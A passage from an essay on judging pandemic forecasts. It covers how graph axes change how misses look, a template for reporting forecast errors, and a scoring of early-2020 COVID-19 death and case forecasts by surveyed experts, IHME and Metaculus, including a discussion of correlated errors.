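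When Yaniv and Foster asked students for ranges that they were 95% sure of, the ranges contained the right answer only 43% of the time. The median student would have had to make them 17 times wider to be right 95% of the time. The usual explanation is overconfidence. An essay co-written by the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern argues that this explanation is premature, because people reasonably trade some accuracy for being informative. That may excuse a narrow range in conversation, but a hospital planning around it needs to know how often it will be wrong.

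### The same miss on two graphs

The axis of a graph can make a miss look bigger or smaller. On a graph 10 centimetres tall with a linear axis from 0 to 10 million deaths, a forecast of 100,000 is 9 millimetres below a toll of a million and looks almost right, while a forecast of 10 million is 9 centimetres above it. If the axis is logarithmic and runs from 10,000 to 100 million, each forecast is 2.5 centimetres from the toll. Extending that axis to run from 1 death to 10 billion shrinks both gaps to 1 centimetre.

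Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, tested how well people understand graphs with linear and logarithmic axes. In April 2020 they showed 2,074 US residents a graph of total US COVID-19 deaths, with the type of axis chosen at random for each person, and asked whether deaths had increased more in the first or the second of two consecutive six-day periods. On the linear graph 84% answered correctly, against 41% on the logarithmic one. For an invented disease, which participants couldn't have read about in the news, the figures were 92% and 10%.

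They also asked people to predict the total number of deaths a week later. The total was 39,014 at the time and rose to 54,256. Mother Jones' *Chart Trivia* (2020) quotes average predictions of 63,429 in the linear group and 71,250 in the logarithmic group, which are 1.17 and 1.31 times the actual total. Mother Jones objected that the logarithmic axis started at 0.1 deaths, though it doubted that many participants noticed.

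The evidence that the axis changed people's opinions is weaker. Romano and colleagues reported that the group shown the linear graph worried more about the health crisis and wanted businesses to stay closed for longer, but was less supportive of closing them in the first place and less likely to wear masks. In a plain comparison of the two groups, none of these differences was statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They became significant only after the researchers adjusted for other answers, including whether people had understood the graph. The type of graph affected that understanding, so adjusting for it can create differences that aren't real.

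Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens' Support*, found that neither kind of graph affected opinions. They surveyed 2,500 Canadians in early April 2020. A third saw cases on a linear axis, a third on a logarithmic axis, and a third saw no graph. All three groups gave similar support to staying at home and similar estimates of when people would return to work. They suggest that people had already made up their minds, or had already seen both kinds of graph in the news. More than half of the respondents gave staying at home the maximum score of 10, which left little room for a graph to raise their support.

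Ryan and Evers (2021), in *Graphs with logarithmic axes distort lay judgments*, asked 266 people to predict COVID-19 cases in four countries up to ten days ahead, and 403 people to do the same for an invented country. The logarithmic axis increased the average absolute error in both studies. But the tests that Ryan and Evers had registered in advance found no significant effect, and neither did an analysis of squared errors. They argue that the registered tests left in extreme answers and wasted information, which is plausible, but an analysis that replaces the planned one deserves less weight. The result that held up in every condition was that most predictions were too low: 77% in the first study and 72% in the second. (*Logarithmic Axis Graphs Distort Lay Judgment*, the preprint of this work, also reports that people who saw logarithmic graphs considered COVID-19 less dangerous.)

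*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), a Lithuanian experiment, helps explain why the results conflict. It tested 95 students with graphs of made-up daily case counts in three countries. Only 42% of those who saw a logarithmic axis could say how many cases there had been on a given day, against 86% with a linear axis. Many in the logarithmic group read the point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500 instead of about 300. But they were better at judging where an outbreak was going, with 96% correctly identifying which of two countries a third would come to resemble, against 60% of the linear group. When students had to predict a number, the logarithmic group guessed too high and the linear group too low.

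Two slides on how to read the linear graph raised the computer science students' average prediction from 414 to 615 and the language students' average from 282 to 406. The correct number was 640. Students given the logarithmic axis also got better at reading it after a similar lesson.

None of these experiments asked people to compare a forecast with what happened. That comparison mostly requires reading values off a graph, which people do badly when the axis is logarithmic. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, a study of how to present a person's risk of dying, 21 of 29 interviewees were confused by a logarithmic scale or thought it misrepresented the risk. But a linear axis hides the size of a tenfold underestimate. The safest approach is to use a logarithmic axis, write the number of deaths next to each point, and label the gap "10 times too low" or "10 times too high".

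### Grading one's own forecast

Forecasters usually choose the words that describe their own misses. On 3 March 2020, when the United States had six confirmed COVID-19 deaths, three writers at a health policy blog predicted between 133,000 and 1,000,000 US deaths. As the confirmed count approached a million, one of them reviewed the forecast in The Incidental Economist's *One Million Dead*. He joked that Epstein, who had predicted 50,000, "was only off by a factor of 20", and said of his own group's forecast, "At least we got the order of magnitude right."

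The blog did do better by log error. Against a toll of a million, its range was 0 to 0.88 units too low, while Epstein's 50,000 was 1.3 units too low. The 50,000 came from a mistaken correction, so the comparison favors Epstein. But "the right order of magnitude" is an easy standard for such a wide range to meet. If it means being within a factor of ten of some number in the range, the writers could have made the same claim after any toll from 13,300 to 10 million. If it means having the same number of digits, the claim became false for almost the whole range once the count passed a million.

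The rest of the post is a better example. The author wrote that the forecast was wrong in three ways. It was too low, because the toll was already at the top of the range and still rising. The model was too simple, because it left out new variants and the social networks through which the virus spreads. The forecast also had no end date, so nobody could say exactly when to check it.

On an online forum, someone who had predicted very high COVID-19 deaths later marked the prediction as false, but added that in some countries deaths had come within about an order of magnitude of it. The verdict was honest, but the added detail made the miss look smaller. Even in the countries where the forecast did best, it was about ten times too high, and it was further off elsewhere.

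The psychologist Philip Tetlock found much the same habit among political experts. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that neither liberals nor conservatives in the United States foresaw how radical Mikhail Gorbachev's Soviet reforms would be. Afterwards almost everyone felt they had been right in some way. Conservatives, who had expected the Soviet system never to change, said that American pressure had forced it to. When Tetlock later went back to experts about their forecasts, those who had been 80% sure had been right only about half the time. One of their favourite defences was that what they predicted had almost happened.

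A near miss is easier to check for a death toll than for a coup or a war, because anyone can calculate how far off the forecast was. A forecast should count as "almost right" only if it falls within a limit that the forecaster set before the outcome was known, and the limit has to be strict enough that a poor forecast would probably fail. A factor of ten isn't very strict. In the earlier example of a new disease, where forecasters know only the range of possible tolls, someone who always guessed a million would be within a factor of ten half the time.

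### A template for reporting a miss

A fair report of a miss needs five things:

1. The forecast and the toll, with the date and the type of count (reported or excess deaths).
2. The ratio between them, and whether the forecast was too high or too low.
3. The difference in deaths.
4. The uncertainty that the forecaster stated, and whether it covered the toll. If the forecaster stated none, say so.
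5. How far off a simple baseline from the same day would have been.

For the low forecaster in the running example, assume the narrow distribution from earlier and a forecast made when 10,000 people had died. The report could read:

> The forecaster predicted 100,000 deaths, and officials had reported 1,000,000 by the end of the pandemic. The forecast was too low by a factor of 10, or 900,000 deaths. The forecaster was 90% sure that the toll would be between 32,000 and 312,000, but it was higher. A guess based on past epidemics that had reached the same size would have been 150,000, too low by a factor of about 7.

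With an equally narrow distribution, the high forecaster's report would be:

> The forecaster predicted 10,000,000 deaths, and officials had reported 1,000,000 by the end of the pandemic. The forecast was 10 times too high, a difference of 9,000,000 deaths. The forecaster was 90% sure that the toll would be between 3.2 million and 31 million, but the reported toll was below that range. A guess based on past epidemics that had reached the same size would have been 150,000, about 7 times too low.

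## The COVID-19 forecasts of early 2020, scored

Several groups forecast the scale of COVID-19 in early 2020 with a number, an end date and a range, so a judge can apply every step to their forecasts. Nearly all of their death forecasts were too low. Most missed by less than a factor of 4, but many of the forecasters were much too confident.

### The British survey

Recchia and colleagues collected almost all of their answers between 7 and 12 April 2020. Their 140 experts included 65 statisticians, 44 mathematical modellers, 35 clinicians and 19 epidemiologists, some of whom held more than one role. The team recruited the experts through social media, so they may not resemble the scientists who advised the government. The 2,086 laypeople came from two survey panels.

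Each person made four predictions for the end of 2020. The table gives the median answers, their log errors, and the share of people whose 75% range contained the outcome.

| Question | Outcome | Experts | Laypeople | Ranges that held the outcome (experts, laypeople) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (0.40 low) | 20,000 (0.58 low) | 36%, 10% |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (0.20 low) | 250,000 (1.41 low) | 40%, 8% |
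| Deaths per 1,000 infections, world | 4.55 | 10 (0.34 high) | 50 (1.04 high) | 42%, 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (0.09 low) | 40 (0.53 high) | 57%, 20% |

The laypeople's death forecast looks better than their understanding of the epidemic because two errors partly cancelled. They greatly underestimated how many people would catch the virus and greatly overestimated the share of those infected who would die. Even so, deaths exceeded their median forecast for the whole year in less than three weeks, since UK hospital deaths alone passed 20,000 on 25 April. Recchia and colleagues mention a German survey from mid-March in which the public's median forecast for the end of the year was exceeded after 16 days.

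Some laypeople found the instructions hard to follow, so the main comparison used only the quarter who scored highest on a numeracy test. Their median forecast of deaths was 25,000, 0.08 log units below the experts', and the difference in relative error was not statistically significant. The experts did clearly better on the other three questions, perhaps because they had seen early estimates of the fatality ratio.

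The outcomes are uncertain too. The death toll is the official count of people who died within 28 days of a positive test, which leaves out anyone who was never tested. Recchia and colleagues estimated infections by dividing the deaths by a fatality ratio of 1.18%, the Imperial College team's estimate from October 2020. If the true ratio was half that, the UK had 12.8 million infections, and the experts' log error on infections rises from 0.20 to 0.50.

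A well-calibrated person's 75% ranges should contain three out of four outcomes on average. The experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8 out of four, and the laypeople's 0.5. Recchia and colleagues asked for a best guess before the range, which tends to keep ranges close to the guess. A different questionnaire might have produced wider ranges.

### The panel of US modellers

Working from the University of Massachusetts, Thomas McAndrew and Nicholas Reich surveyed infectious disease modellers every week from February to May 2020. Their 2022 paper, *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19*, describes 13 surveys with 15 to 22 participants each. McAndrew and Reich averaged the participants' probability distributions, a method called a linear pool.

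The panel's best-known miss was its forecast of US cases. On 16 and 17 March, 18 modellers forecast how many cases the CDC would report on 29 March, according to the question wording quoted in Hot Air's *Experts polled two weeks ago badly underestimated* (2020). Their average estimate was about 20,000, and the CDC's count was 122,653, a log error of 0.79. The panel's own database gives 139,061, which makes the error 0.84. The pooled 80% interval, 10,500 to 81,500, was below both counts.

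If the modellers started from the right count, their average growth rate was off by about 0.15 a day, roughly the difference between cases doubling every three days and every nine. Reported cases also rise when a country tests more, so part of the error may have been about the amount of testing.

The same modellers did much better on deaths. Their central estimate for US deaths in 2020 was 195,000 in the same survey and, according to The Salt Lake Tribune, 245,000 the following week. The COVID Tracking Project, a volunteer effort that compiled state figures, counted 336,802 deaths by the end of the year, which gives log errors of 0.24 and 0.14. Using the CDC's count of 379,705 raises them to 0.29 and 0.19. Fewer than 100 Americans had died when the modellers made the first of these forecasts, yet their pooled forecast already gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths and a 45% chance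 of more than 250,000. The logarithmic score for the 250,000 threshold was 0.80, where lower is better. A 1% forecast would have scored 4.61.

The panel's forecasts were off by a factor of 6 at 12 days and by a factor of less than 2 at nine months. As with Report 9, an error in the doubling time affects a forecast of the total much less than a forecast of the next few weeks. Luck may have helped too, because the panel could get near the year's total without foreseeing the summer and autumn waves.

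The pool's intervals were wide. On 16 March its 90% interval for deaths ran from 6,000 to more than a million. The outcome fell inside the stated interval in all five surveys that asked about deaths. The 90% intervals for the next weekend's cases also contained the outcome all 13 times, and McAndrew and Reich wonder whether these intervals were too wide. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get 13 out of 13 about a quarter of the time, even if the weeks were independent.

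The panel did worst on the number of people already infected, an error that does not show up if only the death forecasts are scored. In early March 2020 its estimates, like those of computer models, were two to three orders of magnitude below most estimates that researchers made a year later.

The panel also made conditional forecasts, whose measured error can depend on who decides whether the condition held. On 27 April the panel forecast that Georgia would have 1,044 new cases a day in mid-May if it loosened its restrictions and 487 if it didn't. Georgia did let businesses reopen, but on 30 April it extended its stay-at-home order for people at high risk. McAndrew and Reich treat the second scenario as closer to events, which gives an error of 18%, where the first would give 75%. Metaculus, comparing its users with the panel, scored the forecast of 1,044 and found an error of 58%. Georgia's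 policy mixed the two scenarios, so a judge should report the error for each.

### The IHME model

The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), at the University of Washington, released one of the first public forecasts for every US state on 25 March 2020, and the White House used it. Its central estimate was about 81,000 US deaths by 4 August, with a 95% interval of 38,000 to 162,000. The count on that date was 156,000, so the log error of the central estimate is 0.28. The Salt Lake Tribune credits this first release with forecasting 162,000 deaths, but that was the top of the interval. Later versions went as low as 60,000, an error of 0.41.

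IHME also got the shape of the epidemic wrong. It had based its model on Wuhan, where a strict lockdown ended the outbreak quickly, so the model projected that the virus would be almost gone from the United States by August. The forecast for Utah fell from 619 deaths to 185 within ten days. The state had 327 deaths in early August, so both forecasts were within a factor of 2 of the actual count, although they differed from each other by more than a factor of 3.

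Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) tested the IHME model in *Learning as We Go* by comparing each state's deaths with the 95% interval published the day before. If the intervals were well calibrated, about 5% of states would fall outside them.

| Forecast for | Inside the interval | Fewer deaths than the interval | More deaths than the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March | 27% | 47% | 26% |
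| 31 March | 33% | 16% | 51% |
| 1 April | 24% | 37% | 39% |
| 2 April | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| 17 April | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 May | 45% | 47% | 8% |

In the first four days, between 51% and 76% of states had death counts outside the forecast intervals. Forecasts made further ahead did no worse. For 1 April, 43% of states had counts inside the intervals published three days earlier, and only 24% had counts inside those published the day before.

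Coverage improved in April, but Marchant and colleagues found that the point forecasts had not improved and that the intervals had become much wider. When IHME revised the model in early May, the intervals narrowed and coverage fell sharply again. The April versions were better on coverage and the May version on interval width, so the interval score, which accounts for both, is a better summary than either measure alone.

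### The Metaculus question

On 27 January 2020, the Metaculus user Jgalt (2020) asked how many people would die "as a result of" the new coronavirus before 2021. Forecasting closed on 1 November 2020, and Metaculus settled the question on 6 May 2022 at 5,078,220 deaths. The community's median forecast was 2.04 million, and the middle half of its distribution ran from 1.52 to 2.91 million (Metaculus, *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel*, 2020).

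That median is a forecast from the autumn. By the time the question closed, countries had already reported about 1.2 million deaths. Comments on *Concerning the recent Wuhan coronavirus outbreak*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, record earlier medians of about 3,500 around the end of January and slightly over 10,000 in early February. Against 5.08 million, those are log errors of 3.2 and 2.7. Yet in the question's first days the community also gave a 2% to 3% chance of more than 100 million deaths. Most users apparently expected the outbreak to fizzle out but kept some probability on a catastrophe, which a median doesn't show.

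It is unclear which estimate produced the 5,078,220. It can't be a count of reported deaths, because governments had reported only 1,813,188 to WHO by the end of 2020. Metaculus settled the question shortly after WHO released new estimates of excess deaths, but WHO's figures for 2020 are lower. Its first estimate, in *The true death toll of COVID-19* (2021), was at least 3 million. *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, part of the Global Burden of Disease study, gives 5.89 million excess deaths for 2020, with an interval of 5.48 to 6.44 million that excludes the Metaculus figure. The number therefore probably comes from another model of excess deaths. Metaculus settled another question about the same toll, *If the total estimated number of novel coronavirus cases before 2021 exceeds* (2020), at 5.67 million.

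| Count for 2020 | Deaths | The forecast of 2.04 million was | Log error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported to WHO | 1.81 million | 1.1 times too high | 0.05 |
| WHO's first excess estimate | at least 3 million | at least 1.5 times too low | at least 0.17 |
| Figure Metaculus used | 5.08 million | 2.5 times too low | 0.40 |
| Global Burden of Disease | 5.89 million | 2.9 times too low | 0.46 |

The forecast was slightly too high against reported deaths and clearly too low against an estimate that includes people who were never tested. The question's wording, deaths "as a result of" the virus, favours the second count. Users who read it that way had to forecast both the epidemic and how badly governments would undercount it. Metaculus' *How many deaths related to COVID-19 will be reported* (2020) asked for the reported count alone. Its community median was 1.51 million and the result was 1.80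 million. The two questions' medians differ by a factor of only 1.35, so users seem to have allowed for some undercounting, but much less than the factor of 2.8 between the two results. The comparison is rough because the questions closed about two months apart.

Two commenters on the forum post made a bet and agreed in advance how to settle it. One had calculated that a randomly chosen person had a 1 in 67 chance of dying from the virus, which implies about 116 million deaths. The other offered odds of 10 to 1 that this was too high by at least an order of magnitude. They set the threshold at 11.6 million deaths by 28 January 2021 and agreed to use Metaculus' list of sources, with WHO at the top. They also allowed two more years if the toll was close to the threshold, because researchers had raised the toll of the 2009 influenza pandemic years afterwards. Every count in the table is far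 below 11.6 million, so the second commenter won.

A third commenter pointed out that the 116 million was an average. The person who calculated it thought there was a two-thirds chance of no pandemic, so his median was close to zero. The 10-to-1 odds partly made up for this. At 1-to-1 odds, the bet would have been bad for him even if his beliefs were exactly right.

### The forecasts side by side

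The table includes three forecasts whose outcomes and conditions came up earlier. The log errors for US deaths in 2020 use the COVID Tracking Project's count.

| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Direction | Log error | Did the stated range hold the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users: 3,500 deaths worldwide in 2020 | End of January | 5.08 million | Low | 3.2 | – |
| Epstein: 500 US deaths, then 5,000 | March | 840,251 by end of 2021 | Low | 3.2, then 2.2 | No range |
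| Report 9: 2.2 million US deaths without restrictions | 16 March | 840,251 by end of 2021, with restrictions | High | 0.42 | Condition never held |
| US panel: 20,000 US cases on 29 March | 16–17 March | 122,653 | Low | 0.79 | No |
| US panel: 195,000 US deaths in 2020 | 16–17 March | 336,802 | Low | 0.24 | Yes |
| Ioannidis: 10,000 US deaths | 17 March | 840,251 by end of 2021 | Low | 1.9 | No |
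| US panel: 245,000 US deaths in 2020 | Late March | 336,802 | Low | 0.14 | Yes |
| IHME: 81,000 US deaths by 4 August | 25 March | 156,000 | Low | 0.28 | Yes, just |
| UK experts: 30,000 UK deaths in 2020 | April | 75,346 | Low | 0.40 | For 36% of them |
| UK laypeople: 20,000 UK deaths in 2020 | April | 75,346 | Low | 0.58 | For 10% of them |
| Metaculus users: 2.04 million deaths worldwide in 2020 | By 1 November | 5.08 million | Low | 0.40 | No (middle half) |

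The log errors can't be used to rank the forecasters because the forecast horizons differ. The Metaculus users made their second forecast with two months to go and the US panel made its first with more than nine, yet the panel's log error is smaller. The death counts also differ, since the 5.08 million is an estimate of all excess deaths, while the US and UK figures are official tallies.

### What one pandemic can prove about a forecaster

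Only three of the 18 modellers in the March survey gave a range that reached the number of cases on 29 March. Commentators treated the ranges as 80% intervals, so about 14 of them should have contained the outcome. If the forecasts had been independent and well calibrated, three or fewer would have contained it about once in 70 million such surveys. But all 18 modellers were forecasting the same number at the same time from the same data. If they had all given the same perfectly calibrated interval, they would all have missed together one time in five.

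Real forecasters are somewhere in between. Suppose n people each give an interval that should hold the outcome with probability p, and let ρ be the correlation between any two people's hits. The variance of the share of hits is

p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With no correlation, this is the usual p(1 − p)/n. The group is therefore equivalent to only n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters.

| Correlation ρ | 18 forecasters | 140 forecasters | 2,086 forecasters |
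|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 140 | 2,086 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 9.4 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of two thousand forecasts is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. A single event can't show what the correlation is, but there are signs that it was high. The typical British expert's forecast of deaths was off by a factor of 2.5, and so was the group's median, as happens when most people err in the same direction. On infections, the typical expert was off by a factor of 3.2 and the median by only 1.6, because the errors went both ways and partly cancelled.

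Correlated errors don't completely excuse the modellers. McAndrew and Reich had asked each of them for the smallest and largest *possible* number of cases, while the 80% interval was for the pooled forecast. If a modeller takes "largest possible" literally, the number of cases should almost never exceed their answer, but it exceeded 15 of the 18 answers within two weeks. That is good evidence that each of those 15 modellers was overconfident, however many colleagues made the same mistake.

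Some published significance tests ignore the correlation between states' errors. Marchant and colleagues calculated that coverage below 88% of states would be significantly worse than 95%, but this assumes that the errors are independent. Their own results suggest they are not, since the misses were mostly on one side on 30 March and mostly on the other a day later. Weekend delays in reporting deaths could cause errors in the same direction in many states at once. Coverage of 24% is too low to attribute to correlated errors, but 84% on a single day in April might be very weak evidence against the forecasts.

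In the British survey, Recchia and colleagues pooled the experts' ranges into one distribution, drew 100 sets of random samples from it to calculate its CRPS, and did the same for the numerate laypeople. For deaths, the experts' average score was 24,301 and the laypeople's was 31,301 (lower is better), with a p-value below 0.001. But that p-value reflects the noise in the sampling, and drawing more samples could make it arbitrarily small. It doesn't measure whether experts would beat laypeople in another pandemic. If the UK toll had been 20,000, the laypeople's median would have been exactly right.

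One person's four answers are also weak evidence of how well calibrated that person is. Even if the questions were independent, a perfectly calibrated person would have a 26% chance of getting two or fewer inside their 75% ranges. These questions were closely linked, because the infection total came from dividing the deaths by the fatality ratio.

One event can still strongly favour one forecast over another. The US panel gave a 45% chance to more than 250,000 deaths. Against someone who gave 1%, the outcome favours the panel by 45 to 1. An alarmist who gave a higher probability would have done even better, so the judge also needs forecasts of other outbreaks. Recchia and colleagues compare forecasts of COVID-19 with forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic. The Ebola forecasters mostly guessed too high and the COVID-19 forecasters too low, but both groups gave ranges that were too narrow. Two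 outbreaks are few, but they are some evidence that overconfidence is more persistent than a tendency to guess too high or too low.

Success is weaker evidence than failure, because a large group of forecasters will usually include someone who was right by chance. If forecasters guess at random across four orders of magnitude, each has a 5% chance of landing within a factor of 1.26 of the death toll. The chance that at least one does so is 60% among 18 forecasters and 99.9% among 140.

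The repeated surveys in the United States are a better test, and they showed little lasting skill in individual modellers. McAndrew and Reich gave more weight to modellers who had scored well in earlier weeks, but this did not significantly improve the pooled forecast because the same people did not keep doing well. The equally weighted pool ranked in the better half of all forecasts on 36 of 44 questions.

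Comparisons between groups were just as unstable. Metaculus found that its users beat the panel on four questions about cases, with an average Brier score of 0.30 against 0.66, and had a smaller average error on four numerical questions. But the panel was closer on two of the three numerical questions about deaths. A commenter on *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert*, another forum post, reported that the experts had broadly outperformed the Metaculus users, then reversed that conclusion after more questions resolved.

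In early May, the two groups also forecast US deaths for all of 2020. The panel's median was 256,000, with an 80% interval from 118,000 to 1.2 million. The Metaculus users' median was 197,000, with an 80% interval from 120,000 to 460,000. Both intervals contained the outcome. The panel's median was closer to it, but the users' interval was narrower. Their scores are nearly equal on the log scale, where a WIS calculated from the median and the 80% interval is 0.107 for the panel and 0.117 for the users.

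Asking more questions helps only if they are about different things. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* scored the blog's author and two readers on 20 predictions for 2020, mostly about the pandemic. Two of the three did worse than if they had answered 50% to everything. All three had been at least 90% sure, wrongly, that lockdowns in the San Francisco Bay Area would end by November. The author warned that the ranking could be coincidence, but he trusted the winner because he already knew that person was a successful trader and gambler. That earlier record came from many unrelated bets, so it was better evidence than 20 questions about one year.
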